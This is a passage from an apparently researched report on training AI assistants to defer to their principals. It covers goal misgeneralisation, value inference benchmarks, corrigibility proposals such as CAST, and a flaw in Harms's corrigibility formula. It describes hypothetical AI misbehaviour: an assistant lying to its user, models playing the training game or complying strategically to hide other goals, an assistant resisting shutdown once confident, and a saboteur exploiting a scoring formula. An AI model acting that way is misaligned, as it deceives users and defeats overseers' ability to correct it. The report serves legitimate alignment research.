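Because κ = κ0 in every training episode, the two assistants maximise the same function and earn the same reward. Adding more items doesn't change this. With thousands of items, a list can be harder to learn than a general rule, but a list of attitudes to price would still have only one entry. The assistants behave differently when a principal wants a novel from a struggling local bookshop and is happy to pay full price. D buys it there, while M orders a cheaper copy online.

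A shared value may come from shared circumstances. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples and avoid monsters. It could also pick up shields, which destroyed monsters on contact. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, with monsters present nearly throughout. In 200-step tests, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, so it got fewer apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, didn't have this problem.

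They also imagine an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she liked to meet friends in restaurants. During the pandemic she asks for a video call. The assistant knows that she prefers one, but its goal is to book restaurants, so it falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch the virus.

A trainer can expose a value that all the current principals share by adding principals who don't share it, such as people who would rather support a local shop. This works for any value the trainer thinks of. But Shah and colleagues point out that training always has many fixed features, such as the absence of a major world war, and that it is very hard to anticipate all the ones that matter. They also discuss keeping several models that fit the training data and asking a person whenever the models disagree. If some models would buy the novel locally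 and others online, the assistant would check with the principal. But such an assistant might ask too often, and it wouldn't ask at all if every model had learned the same fixed value.

### What success across many changes implies

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent must have learned an approximate *causal model* of its environment if it does well under a large enough set of changes to that environment. A causal model describes which things affect which others, and how strongly. One might similarly hope that an assistant that copes with enough variety in people's preferences must have understood where those preferences come from.

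In their setting, the agent observes part of the environment and makes one decision. A *local intervention* changes one variable without regard to the others, for example by fixing its value. Interventions can also come in mixtures, each applied with some probability. The agent knows which mixture σ is in force and follows a policy π_σ. Suppose that for every mixture,

E[U | π_σ] ≥ max_π E[U | π, σ] − δ,

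where U is the utility and δ is the most regret the agent ever has. For almost all environments, someone who knew only the agent's policies could then work out an approximate causal model. The errors in its probabilities grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and disappear when δ is zero.

The proof looks for the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a principal wants B with probability p and otherwise wants A, and the assistant has to choose before hearing from the principal. An experimenter makes the principal want B with probability q, leaves the preference alone otherwise, and tells the assistant about this. The probability that the principal wants B is now

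q + (1 − q)p,

and the best choice changes from A to B when this passes ½. If the assistant switches at q = 0.444, the experimenter can calculate that p = 0.1. An assistant with a regret of up to 0.02 could switch anywhere between 0.433 and 0.456, which would put the estimate between about 0.08 and 0.12.

This example treats the principal's preference as part of the environment. Richens and Everitt themselves leave out changes to the utility function, and they assume that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, which rules out an assistant that can influence its principal. (They expect that their theorems would extend to such cases.)

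The guarantee also covers only the changes under which the agent does well. The theorem requires low regret under interventions on every variable in the environment. If the attitude to price never changes, success with 10,000 different items doesn't meet that condition. Richens and Everitt expect agents that cope with a smaller set of changes to still have some causal knowledge, though less.

Even the full theorem covers only an agent's knowledge and doesn't establish its goals. Richens and Everitt prove that an accurate causal model of an environment is enough to find good policies for any utility function in that environment. An assistant that understood its principals perfectly could use that understanding to serve them, to save them money they would rather spend, or to raise its own score.

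### Limits that developers want to keep

Developers deliberately keep some values the same across principals. The most direct way to find out whether an assistant holds "don't help poison people" as a fixed value would be to train it with principals who want help with poisoning and reward it for helping, which no responsible developer would do.

Constantin reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) that most rules in OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2026 are defaults that users and developers can change, and that firm limits apply only where people need protection. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries and trains its models to respect them. Developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and developers.

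A model might respect a firm limit because it holds the limit as a value, or because OpenAI wants it respected. No request from a user can reveal which, since the model should refuse in either case. The two motives would lead to different behavior only if OpenAI changed the limit, and OpenAI does change the status of its rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old one and found the red lines unchanged. But OpenAI had moved the rule about controlling and communicating side effects from the root level, which only OpenAI can set, to a level that users can override. This change may make little practical difference, but revisions of this kind could make it possible to distinguish the two motives.

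A trainer could vary the developer's limits in simulation, much as Zhang and colleagues varied safety rules. But an attacker could then try to remove any limit that the model has learned to treat as changeable by posing as the developer. Developers therefore have good reason to leave some values fixed if they are confident those values are right. Values that every principal happened to share, and that nobody chose, are more worrying.

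### Following the wrong thing

An assistant's goal can also depend on something outside itself, but on the wrong thing. For example, the agent in the coloured-spheres task learned to follow a partner bot. The correct order of the spheres changed at random in every episode, so no single stored route could have earned full reward. Shah and colleagues note that the reward depended only on the agent's own visits to the spheres, not on following the partner.

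When the partner went the wrong way, the agent did far worse than one that moved at random, though it still got around obstacles competently. Training had varied the goal in every episode but never the partner's reliability, so adding more goals would not have helped. Shah and colleagues repeat a suggestion from the agent's developers to train with a wider range of partners so that the agent learns whom to follow.

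An assistant that works for people could make similar mistakes:

| What the assistant might follow | When this differs from the principal's preference |
|---|---|
| The latest message | The principal has made a slip, or someone else is typing |
| The account holder's wishes | A parent has set up the account for an adult child |
| The principal's usual choice | The principal has changed their mind |
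| What people like the principal tend to want | The principal is unusual |

Each row describes a distinguishing episode that a trainer could add. Variation can therefore rule out any mistake the trainer has thought of, as long as the grader knows what the principal really wants in the new episodes, but it can't show that the list of mistakes is complete.

Asking the principal questions isn't proof of deference either. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten sample conversations about evaluating expressions such as j + o − 6. In each sample, the computer asked the user for the values of the two unknown letters and then gave the answer. Gopher did well on new expressions with one or three unknowns, but when an expression had none, such as 6 + 2, it asked questions like "What's 6?" before answering. Every sample had required questions, so the model could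 learn to ask them even when it didn't need information. Samples without unknowns would have distinguished that habit from asking to find something out.

### Surface wishes

An assistant can pay attention to the right person and still misunderstand what that person cares about. Suppose a patient always chooses doctors who explain the treatment well, and all of them happen to be family doctors. An assistant could conclude either that the patient wants good explanations or that the patient wants family doctors.

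This example comes from Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, who tested which kind of conclusion language models draw. Their test first ties a value to a superficial feature, and then separates them:

1. Show the model 5, 20 or 40 choices by one user. The user might always prefer an option that avoids harm and uses formal language to one that promotes justice and uses informal language.
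2. Swap the pairings. One option now avoids harm in informal language, and the other promotes justice in formal language.
3. Ask the model which option the user would choose.

The *deep value generalisation rate* is the share of answers that follow the value instead of the superficial feature. Guessing would give 0.5. The rate was 0.30 across about 105,000 answers from nine models dating from 2024 and 2025. The best model reached 0.40, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones.

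More examples made no difference, because each one fitted both explanations equally well. Reasoning step by step lowered the rate to 0.25, perhaps because the superficial features often appeared in the models' reasoning. Telling the models to go by the deeper value raised the rate only to 0.33. Yet the models did well when the researchers told them which values the options expressed, so the main difficulty seems to be inferring a value from someone's choices.

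The test measures whether models favour values or surface features when the evidence supports both equally, and these models favoured surface features. A rate of 0.30 doesn't mean that they were wrong 70% of the time. Someone who picks formal language 40 times in a row may well care about it, and Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that the answer based on values isn't always the reasonable one. The models learned only from examples in the prompt, so the results don't show what further training would do. Newer models may also do better.

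A trainer can separate an assistant that follows principals' values from one that follows superficial features by choosing the values and features independently, so that the usual pairing fails in some share α of episodes. An assistant that follows the superficial feature then loses reward in those episodes. Adding principals isn't enough by itself, because if people who like formal language also tend to hold a particular value, most of the new principals who like formal language will hold it too.

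Deciding which of a user's conflicting wishes should count is harder. Ashkinaze and colleagues draw on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between what people want in the moment and what they want to want on reflection. A user might want to send an angry email now but regret it tomorrow. As with preferences that change during an episode, training can favour either wish, depending on which one the grader rewards.

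The updated Model Spec takes a position on this in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. It says the model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think longer, and may raise such points, but shouldn't treat its own prediction of what the user will eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". An assistant could learn this rule from suitable training episodes, but only because OpenAI had already chosen how to grade them.

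### Serving the score, or another goal

Even if the trainer has found and separated every shared value, wrong target and superficial feature, the assistant may still track its principals' preferences for some reason other than deference.

*Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, a 2022 Cold Takes essay by Ajeya Cotra, describes a hypothetical company that trains a very capable system called Alex on many kinds of tasks, with rewards based largely on human judgement. Alex comes to understand how its training works and how its evaluators think, as a student might know how a professor's politics affect the marking. This gives Alex an incentive to "play the training game", which means behaving well where evaluators can tell and exploiting their blind spots where they can't.

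Alex might do this because it wants reward. Or it might serve its principals in training because a good record will help it pursue some other goal later (*strategic compliance*). The deceptive alignment that Hubinger and colleagues describe is an example of strategic compliance.

The trainer records a score r. A deferential system maximises u(o, θ), and a score-seeker maximises r. A strategic complier has its own goal, but it also maximises r as long as it believes a high score serves that goal. If r = u(o, θ) in every episode, all three behave identically for every possible θ. Regret-based training can't separate them, because they all have zero regret.

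In Cold Takes' *Appendices* to the essay, Cotra considers whether more varied evaluators would help, such as having a Democrat talk to Alex while a Republican scores the replies. Cotra agrees that uncertainty about who is scoring could make Alex less manipulative, but argues that it would change only the best strategy for getting reward, not Alex's motive. Alex could look for clues about the likely evaluator, or use tactics such as flattery that work on almost everyone.

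Variety might even encourage score-seeking. Cotra argues that in a narrow range of tasks, developers could conceivably ensure that "be helpful, honest and harmless" earns the most reward every time. She argues that in a very wide range with many tricky cases, simple habits like this fail more often, and working out how to maximise reward in each new episode works better. This is a serious argument against relying on variety alone, although it depends on evaluators making mistakes that the model can exploit.

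Correcting the score doesn't expose a score-seeker either. If the trainer notices that r differs from u(o, θ) and fixes it, the tie returns. Cotra makes a similar point about developers who go back and penalise bad behaviour they discover later. Alex could aim for the score that remains after all corrections.

The trainer can still catch a score-seeker that predicts wrongly. One idea is to let Alex talk to people who believe the Earth is flat while people who know better score its honesty. Alex would then lose reward for telling the flat-Earthers what they want to hear. But it could learn to behave as if the best-informed evaluators available were always scoring, and go on deceiving people about anything those evaluators can't check.

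Tests outside training can reveal more. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes "honest tests", in which developers credibly offer a high reward for harmful or unproductive behaviour. A reward-seeker takes the offer, even though it knows the developers will then try to remove this tendency. The table assumes the principal opposes the harmful behaviour.

| System | Any preference used in training | Honest test | Believes that nobody will ever check |
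|---|---|---|---|
| Deferential | Serves the principal | Declines | Serves the principal |
| Score-seeker | Serves the principal | Accepts | Hard to predict |
| Strategic complier | Serves the principal | Declines, to keep its cover | Pursues its own goal |

Honest tests don't separate strategic compliance from deference. Separating them would take a situation in which the system believes it no longer needs to comply, and developers would have to fake that situation convincingly. *The behavioral selection model* gives some reason for optimism, because a system that often mistakes fake opportunities for real ones may reveal itself, and training could then remove its goal. But more capable systems should be harder to fool. Cotra gives the example of a system that discovers a security flaw using knowledge no human has, and so could be fairly sure that its developers hadn't planted the flaw as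 a test.

### Are simpler goals likelier?

One reply is that a trainer doesn't have to rule out every alternative, because training favours simple goals and "do what the principal wants" is very simple. *The behavioral selection model* supports part of this reply. It compares training to Bayesian updating, in which the odds of one motive over another depend on a prior as well as on how well each motive performs. Roughly,

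log odds after training = log prior odds + effect of the difference in reward.

If two motives always earn the same reward, the last term is zero, and the odds depend only on the prior. Simplicity is one source of that prior, so simplicity matters most when varying preferences doesn't distinguish the motives.

Simplicity doesn't consistently favour deference. It favours "do what the principal wants" over the longer rule "do what the principal wants, but always at the lowest price". But a language model may already lean towards low prices before its training as an assistant begins, and acting on that leaning is quicker than checking each principal's attitude to price. "Follow the latest message" is also probably a simpler rule than identifying the principal and working out what they prefer. The models that Ashkinaze and colleagues tested likewise picked up superficial features more easily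 than values.

There are arguments both for and against expecting strategic compliance. Many long-term goals would lead a system to comply in training, which makes it more likely that training produces one of them. But such a system has to keep reasoning about why compliance serves its goal, and any pressure towards speed discourages that reasoning. *The behavioral selection model* also suggests that if the system only ever pursues reward in training, its other goal could fade, leaving a score-seeker.

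A preference for simple goals can decide between goals that earn equal reward, but it may not outweigh a difference in reward. Cotra accepts that training might favor honesty if it earned almost as much reward as playing the training game, but expects it to earn significantly less because of evaluators' blind spots. Whenever the grader misreads the principal, the preference for simple goals would have to outweigh the extra reward that a score-seeker earns. The reply is therefore much stronger when the grading is accurate.

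Training doesn't always find the behaviour that earns the most reward, which gives the prior more influence. *The behavioral selection model* argues that many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without using certain tricks that would have earned more reward, because they never tried them. Developers may also make the motives they want more likely by describing them clearly to the model. In the experiments on o3, however, a later checkpoint showed more score-seeking than an earlier one.

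Researchers could test how far such arguments can be trusted. Cotra says it would be persuasive if they showed that a model can recognise red objects, rewarded it for approaching them, and correctly predicted that it would approach purple ones instead because training produces that goal more naturally. Many such successful predictions, in different areas, would show that researchers understand which goals training favours. Anyone who expects simplicity to produce deference needs a similar record with tied goals. Langosco and colleagues' maze agent shows why this is difficult. "Go to the yellow thing" and "go to the line" seem equally simple, yet the agent strongly favoured the yellow gem.

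## Rewarding openness to correction instead of preference satisfaction

An assistant that has learned to satisfy whatever its principal prefers may still refuse correction. It listens to the principal to learn those preferences, so once it is confident that it knows them, it can treat an objection as the principal's mistake and carry on.

### When there is nothing left to learn

This problem is usually called *fully updated deference*. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as an objection from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to the work of Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. The objection is that an assistant in an assistance game defers only while it is uncertain about θ.

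Suppose the assistant thinks the principal wants item A with probability p and item B otherwise. Delivering the right item is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. The principal knows which item they want but mistakenly names the other 5% of the time. If p is at least ½, delivering A without asking has an expected value of p, while asking and following the answer has an expected value of 0.95. Asking therefore adds 0.95 − p when p is below 0.95.

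| Probability of A | Value of asking | If the principal says "B" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.45 | delivers B |
| 0.80 | 0.15 | delivers B |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | delivers B |
| 0.99 | 0 | delivers A |

In the last row, the assistant hears "B" and applies Bayes' rule. It still gives A a probability of 84%, because a slip of the tongue is more likely than a preference it had almost ruled out.

If the assistant's estimate is sound, it is right to overrule the principal. But if the principal wants C, which the assistant never considered, the assistant may still become certain of A or B. The 2022 essay gives a more extreme example, an AI that aims to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. It would ask people which colour they prefer, but it couldn't learn from their answers that they don't want the paperclips.

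The prospect of learning can cause trouble even while the assistant is still uncertain. Suppose p is 0.5 and the principal moves to switch it off. It has three options:

- Deliver its best guess now, worth 0.5.
- Let the principal switch it off and fetch the item themselves, worth 0.8 because they know what they want but sometimes fail to get it.
- Stay on, watch the principal until it is 95% sure, and then deliver, worth 0.95.

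If the first two were the only options, the assistant would accept being switched off. The third gives it a reason to resist.

Making θ impossible to learn doesn't help. If the assistant can't learn anything about θ from the principal's behaviour, it has no reason to defer and will do what is best on average across the possible values of θ. Any behaviour informative enough to make deference worthwhile also lets the assistant learn about θ and then stop deferring.

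This only matters if the assistant's starting assumptions are wrong, as a defender of assistance games could point out. But that means developers have to get those assumptions right before the assistant becomes hard to correct. By default, the assistant would resist changes to them for the same reason it would resist changes to any other goal.

### Preferences that keep changing

One might hope that training with preference revisions would solve this, since a principal who keeps changing their mind always leaves something to learn. Suppose the principal switches between A and B with a 10% chance each day, and today gives a reliable answer, "A". After n days, the probability that they still want A is

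½(1 + 0.8^n),

so the value of another reliable answer is ½(1 − 0.8^n). That is 0.10 after one day, 0.18 after two and 0.34 after five. The reason to ask does come back.

But the assistant only has a reason to ask about things it expects to change. It will keep checking whether the principal wants A or B, but still have no reason to accept a correction to its list of options. If it can predict from the principal's diary or facial expression when they will switch, it no longer needs to ask about that either. And if each question carries a penalty, the assistant would avoid it by getting the principal to settle on one item for good, which is a new incentive for manipulation.

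An assistant that expects to adapt well to future changes in its principal's preferences has more to lose from being switched off. Changing those preferences during training helps teach the assistant to keep up with its principal, but it doesn't give the assistant a reason to accept correction when it thinks it knows better.

### Making correction the goal

In 2024, Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a different goal, *Corrigibility as Singular Target* (CAST). The agent's only goal would be to keep its principal able to understand it, correct it and shut it down. It would treat itself as a tool that may have flaws its principal needs to fix.

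*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) gives short examples of how this would work. In one, a principal tells an agent to throw away all the food in the pantry, but the agent notices that some tins are still good and donates them to a food bank. Potham and Harms count this as a failure because the agent was pursuing something other than the principal's power to correct it. An assistant with a pointer might well make the donation if it predicted that the principal would be pleased.

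In another example, the agent finds a refrigerator door open. If closing it is wrong, the principal can easily open it again, but if leaving it open is wrong, the food may spoil. So the agent closes the door and tells the principal, without needing to know whether the principal wants it open.

The same goal gives the agent a reason to obey orders, even when it is certain that it knows what the principal wants. An order to draw cats is an attempt to correct the agent's current behaviour of not drawing cats, so ignoring the order would reduce the principal's power.

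In this report's terms, that is a fixed value, but an unusual one, because it doesn't favour any item and gives the agent no reason to protect its other plans. It is also hard to tell from a pointer in most training, because when people ask for what they want, an agent with either one delivers it. To tell them apart, an episode needs an order that conflicts with what the agent confidently predicts the principal would prefer, and a grader that rewards following the order.

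Harms wants this to be the only goal because any other would give the agent reasons to resist correction. Hudson's transformation, by contrast, is meant to make almost any goal corrigible. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses five objectives: deference, keeping the off switch available, truthfulness, low impact and a limited reward for the task. Nayebi ranks them so that no gain in a lower one can make up for a loss in a higher one, and proves that this design produces corrigible behaviour in a formal off-switch game.

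A purely corrigible agent is only as good as its principal. Harms accepts that if the principal ordered a bioweapon, the agent should check repeatedly that the principal understood the consequences and then build it. The agent could refuse the same request from an ordinary user if its principal had told it to. Potham and Harms want training and certification for principals, and technical limits on some harmful actions regardless of who orders them. Those limits are sensible, but they have to come from outside the agent's goal or they become a second goal.

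### Scoring against values the principal might have held

Harms also tried to write the goal as a formula. The idea is to ask whether the world would still respond properly if the principal had wanted something else. Let v and v′ be two possible sets of values, drawn independently from a distribution Q. Write f(v′, a_v) for the outcome when the principal's real values are v′ but they give the order that someone with values v would give. In simplified notation, the principal's power is

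E[v(f(v′, a_v)) − v(f(v′, a_v′))].

The first term measures how good the outcome is according to the values behind the order. The second term is a baseline in which the order comes from the other set of values.

Suppose Q gives equal probability to wanting A and wanting B, and the right item is again worth 1. An obedient assistant scores 1 on the first term and ½ on the second, because the two sets of values agree half the time. The principal's power is the difference, ½. An assistant that reads the principal's mind and ignores their orders scores ½ on both terms, so the principal's power is zero. Harms describes a queen whose orders have no effect because her servants bring her favourite food whatever she orders.

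This scoring deals with the problem of fully updated deference. Even when an assistant is certain that the principal wants A, its score still depends on what would happen if they asked for B, so it has a reason to listen no matter how much it learns about the principal.

That only works if Q is fixed in advance. Suppose Q instead matched the actual probabilities, with a chance p that the principal wants A. The obedient assistant's score would then be

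1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p).

At p = 1 this score is zero, so the assistant would again have no reason to listen. At p = 0.9 it is 0.18, and at p = 0.5 it is 0.5, so the assistant could nearly triple its score by making the principal's wishes more random. Harms therefore chose a fixed Q that favours simpler values, and called the choice somewhat arbitrary. Q still has to be broad enough, because if it leaves out people who want C, the formula gives no credit for being ready to hear a request for C.

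Rewarding power alone doesn't stop an agent from changing what the principal values. Harms therefore multiplied the agent's effect on power by a number between 0 and 1 that falls as the principal's likely values move away from what they would have been had the agent done nothing. He acknowledged that this was too blunt. It would penalise an agent for discussing the history of philosophy, and could stop it from protecting the principal against manipulation by someone else.

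### The flaw in the formula

In 2025, Harms reported a much worse problem in the subtracted term. The agent can raise its score by making the baseline terrible.

If the example had a third outcome, a disaster worth −10 to everyone, a saboteur could outscore the obedient assistant. The saboteur compares the principal's order with their real values, obeys if they differ, and causes the disaster if they match. In the baseline, the order and values always match, so the second term is −10. In the first term they match half the time, which gives ½ × 1 + ½ × (−10) = −4.5. The saboteur's score is therefore −4.5 + 10 = 5.5, eleven times the obedient assistant's.

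| Assistant | Harms's formula | Without the subtracted term | Result when a principal wants A and asks for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the order | 0.5 | 1 | A |
| Reads minds, ignores orders | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Always delivers A | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Saboteur | 5.5 | −4.5 | Disaster |

Real people mostly ask for what they want, so the saboteur would cause the disaster nearly every time. If the subtracted term is dropped, the obedient assistant scores highest again in this case. But Harms expects the repaired formula to produce bad behavior when orders are ambiguous. The agent might then do what would suit most of the values in Q, such as gathering resources. He recommends keeping the original formula only as a warning. Few people had checked the mathematics closely, and none of the researchers who read it seem to have noticed the problem.

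The informal description has changed too. Harms originally thought that a corrigible agent whose principal died should finish its current orders and shut down. In *Should Corrigibility Edge Cases Provoke Shutdown?* (2026), Harms now thinks the agent should stop acting on the world but stay aware, because if it is wrong about the death, people can correct it more easily while it is still listening. This is a small revision, but anyone writing training examples would have to choose between the two.

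### What researchers have tried

Potham and Harms's paper is a plan for experiments, with no results. They propose several ways to train a model:

- supervised training on conversations that show corrigible behaviour, some written by people and some by other models
- feedback from AI graders that have instructions describing corrigibility
- reinforcement learning with simulated principals and a formal measure of corrigibility as the reward
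- adversarial training, in which testers look for failures and add them to the training data

Potham and Harms replace the word "corrigibility" with an invented one, "anapartistic", because models associate "corrigibility" with distracting ideas, such as weighing the interests of many parties. They define the new word through labelled examples like the one about the pantry. They would then repeat the successful methods on models from 7 billion to over 70 billion parameters. In a later test, the principal would tell the model how to treat users, then give a new instruction that conflicts with the first. This revises the principal's preferences, but it tests whether the model obeys the new instruction rather than whether it can infer a change.

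By late 2026, researchers had tried several parts of this approach. *Less is Enough* (2026) used a language model to write examples in which a user announces a shutdown or modification and the model must choose between accepting and objecting. *Curveball Steering* (2026) studied how to change a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal activity. It covered eight traits, including humour, wealth-seeking and corrigibility, and its corrigibility data contained 2,067 multiple-choice questions. For testing, *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts shutdown requests at different points in records of real tasks. This makes it easy to produce new tests, which is useful because models may recognise familiar ones and behave differently.

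These studies treat corrigibility as one behaviour among many. It seems that no one has yet run the main experiment, which is to train a capable model with corrigibility as its only goal and then check whether the corrigibility survives further training. Harms (2026), in *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, awarded money to about a dozen teams and saw no "huge leaps" in the past year's publications, but called Hudson's work perhaps the clearest advance.

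Other work on training gives mixed evidence for the plan. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) found that supervised training generalised better when it taught the reason for a behaviour alongside examples, which favours explaining why donating the tins was wrong. It also found that later training could erase a behaviour, even when that training was harmless. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on documents about well-behaved AIs did not improve its behaviour in more realistic tests. Both results bear on whether a model would stay corrigible, though neither is specifically about corrigibility.

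### Do near misses correct themselves?

Researchers hope that an almost corrigible agent will help people fix its remaining flaws, since nobody expects training to produce a perfectly corrigible one at the first attempt. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* quotes an early version of this argument by Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. He argued that even an agent with only a rough knowledge of its overseer's preferences knows that the overseer would want that knowledge to improve. Agents that start out slightly wrong in different ways should therefore end up in the same place, like balls rolling into a basin.

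Most goals don't make an agent open to having them corrected. An agent that wants 60% paperclips and 40% staples has no wish to become one that wants only paperclips, even if its designers intended that. But an agent that is corrigible towards experts and not towards beginners should at least let the experts fix that defect.

The argument works only if people notice the flaw, know how to repair it, and have an agent that lets them. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* accepts that the agent may cooperate but doubts that people will meet the other two conditions. It compares developers to shipbuilders who can test only on a lake, but whose ship must survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. They can fix every leak they see, but if they don't understand how the ocean differs from the lake, more testing on the lake won't show them what will break.

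Suppose an agent has 100 flaws, tests can reveal 80 of them, and each round of testing removes half of the remaining detectable ones. After seven rounds, the agent would look almost perfect, with fewer than one detectable flaw left on average, but it would still have the other 20. Some repairs may also only hide a flaw, since training against a bad behaviour can remove the behaviour without removing its cause.

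An agent might seek an imagined overseer's approval only on matters where the overseer knows more than it does. It would look corrigible while it knew little and become less corrigible as it learned. The agent might not know this about itself, so its honesty wouldn't do much to reveal the flaw.

The essay works through such cases and concludes that this route is "near guaranteed to fail". That is a strong conclusion to draw from imagined designs, and the essay concedes that deliberately searching for flaws can exaggerate the risk. It also grants that each repair helps a little. But the objection doesn't depend on the exact odds, because an agent's willingness to be corrected doesn't help with a flaw that nobody can see.

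Harms now largely agrees. He adds that two agents can behave similarly despite having very different designs, so the last step to full corrigibility might require building a new kind of system rather than adjusting the old one. He still considers corrigibility the best target available, but thinks iteration needs a much better theory of how minds work, and that it would be wiser to wait before building such systems at all. The earlier experiments on user feedback give another reason for doubt. If graders reward flattery slightly more than honest reports of flaws, training pushes the agent out of the corrigibility basin.

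### One concept or several

Harms's case for CAST also depends on corrigibility being a single, fairly simple idea that produces obedience, openness, caution and acceptance of shutdown. *Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal* (2024) supports the proposal but raises the concern that people who try to describe corrigibility come up with different concepts, many of which don't seem workable. Nayebi also builds something called corrigibility from five separate objectives.

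If corrigibility is a bundle of separate behaviours, training could make a model store a set of those behaviours, much as it might store a set of values. Harms expects a model trained on examples to begin by memorising responses and then to pursue a jumble of aims, which would merge into one only with luck or careful further work. Trainers could test for a common idea behind the behaviours by leaving every example of shutdown out of the training data, teaching the model the other behaviours, and then checking whether it accepts a shutdown request. Success would be some evidence for such an idea, though a language model will already have read about shutdown elsewhere.

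Manipulation is the hardest part to define. A principal who asks an agent to teach them philosophy wants it to influence their views, within limits that nobody knows how to state. One suggestion is to allow the agent only as much influence as that kind of request ordinarily involves. Harms thinks this could work but worries that the agent might misuse the influence it is allowed, for example by trading it to a propagandist for resources.

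Harms would start with uncontroversial examples from a narrow set of tasks and train the agent to be passive everywhere else. This seems prudent, but it leaves a familiar problem. Suppose two agents could one day find words that would reliably change what their principal wants. One would count the change as damage to the principal, and the other as a legitimate revision to obey. Until they can find those words, they may behave identically in every training episode, in which case training would not favor either one.
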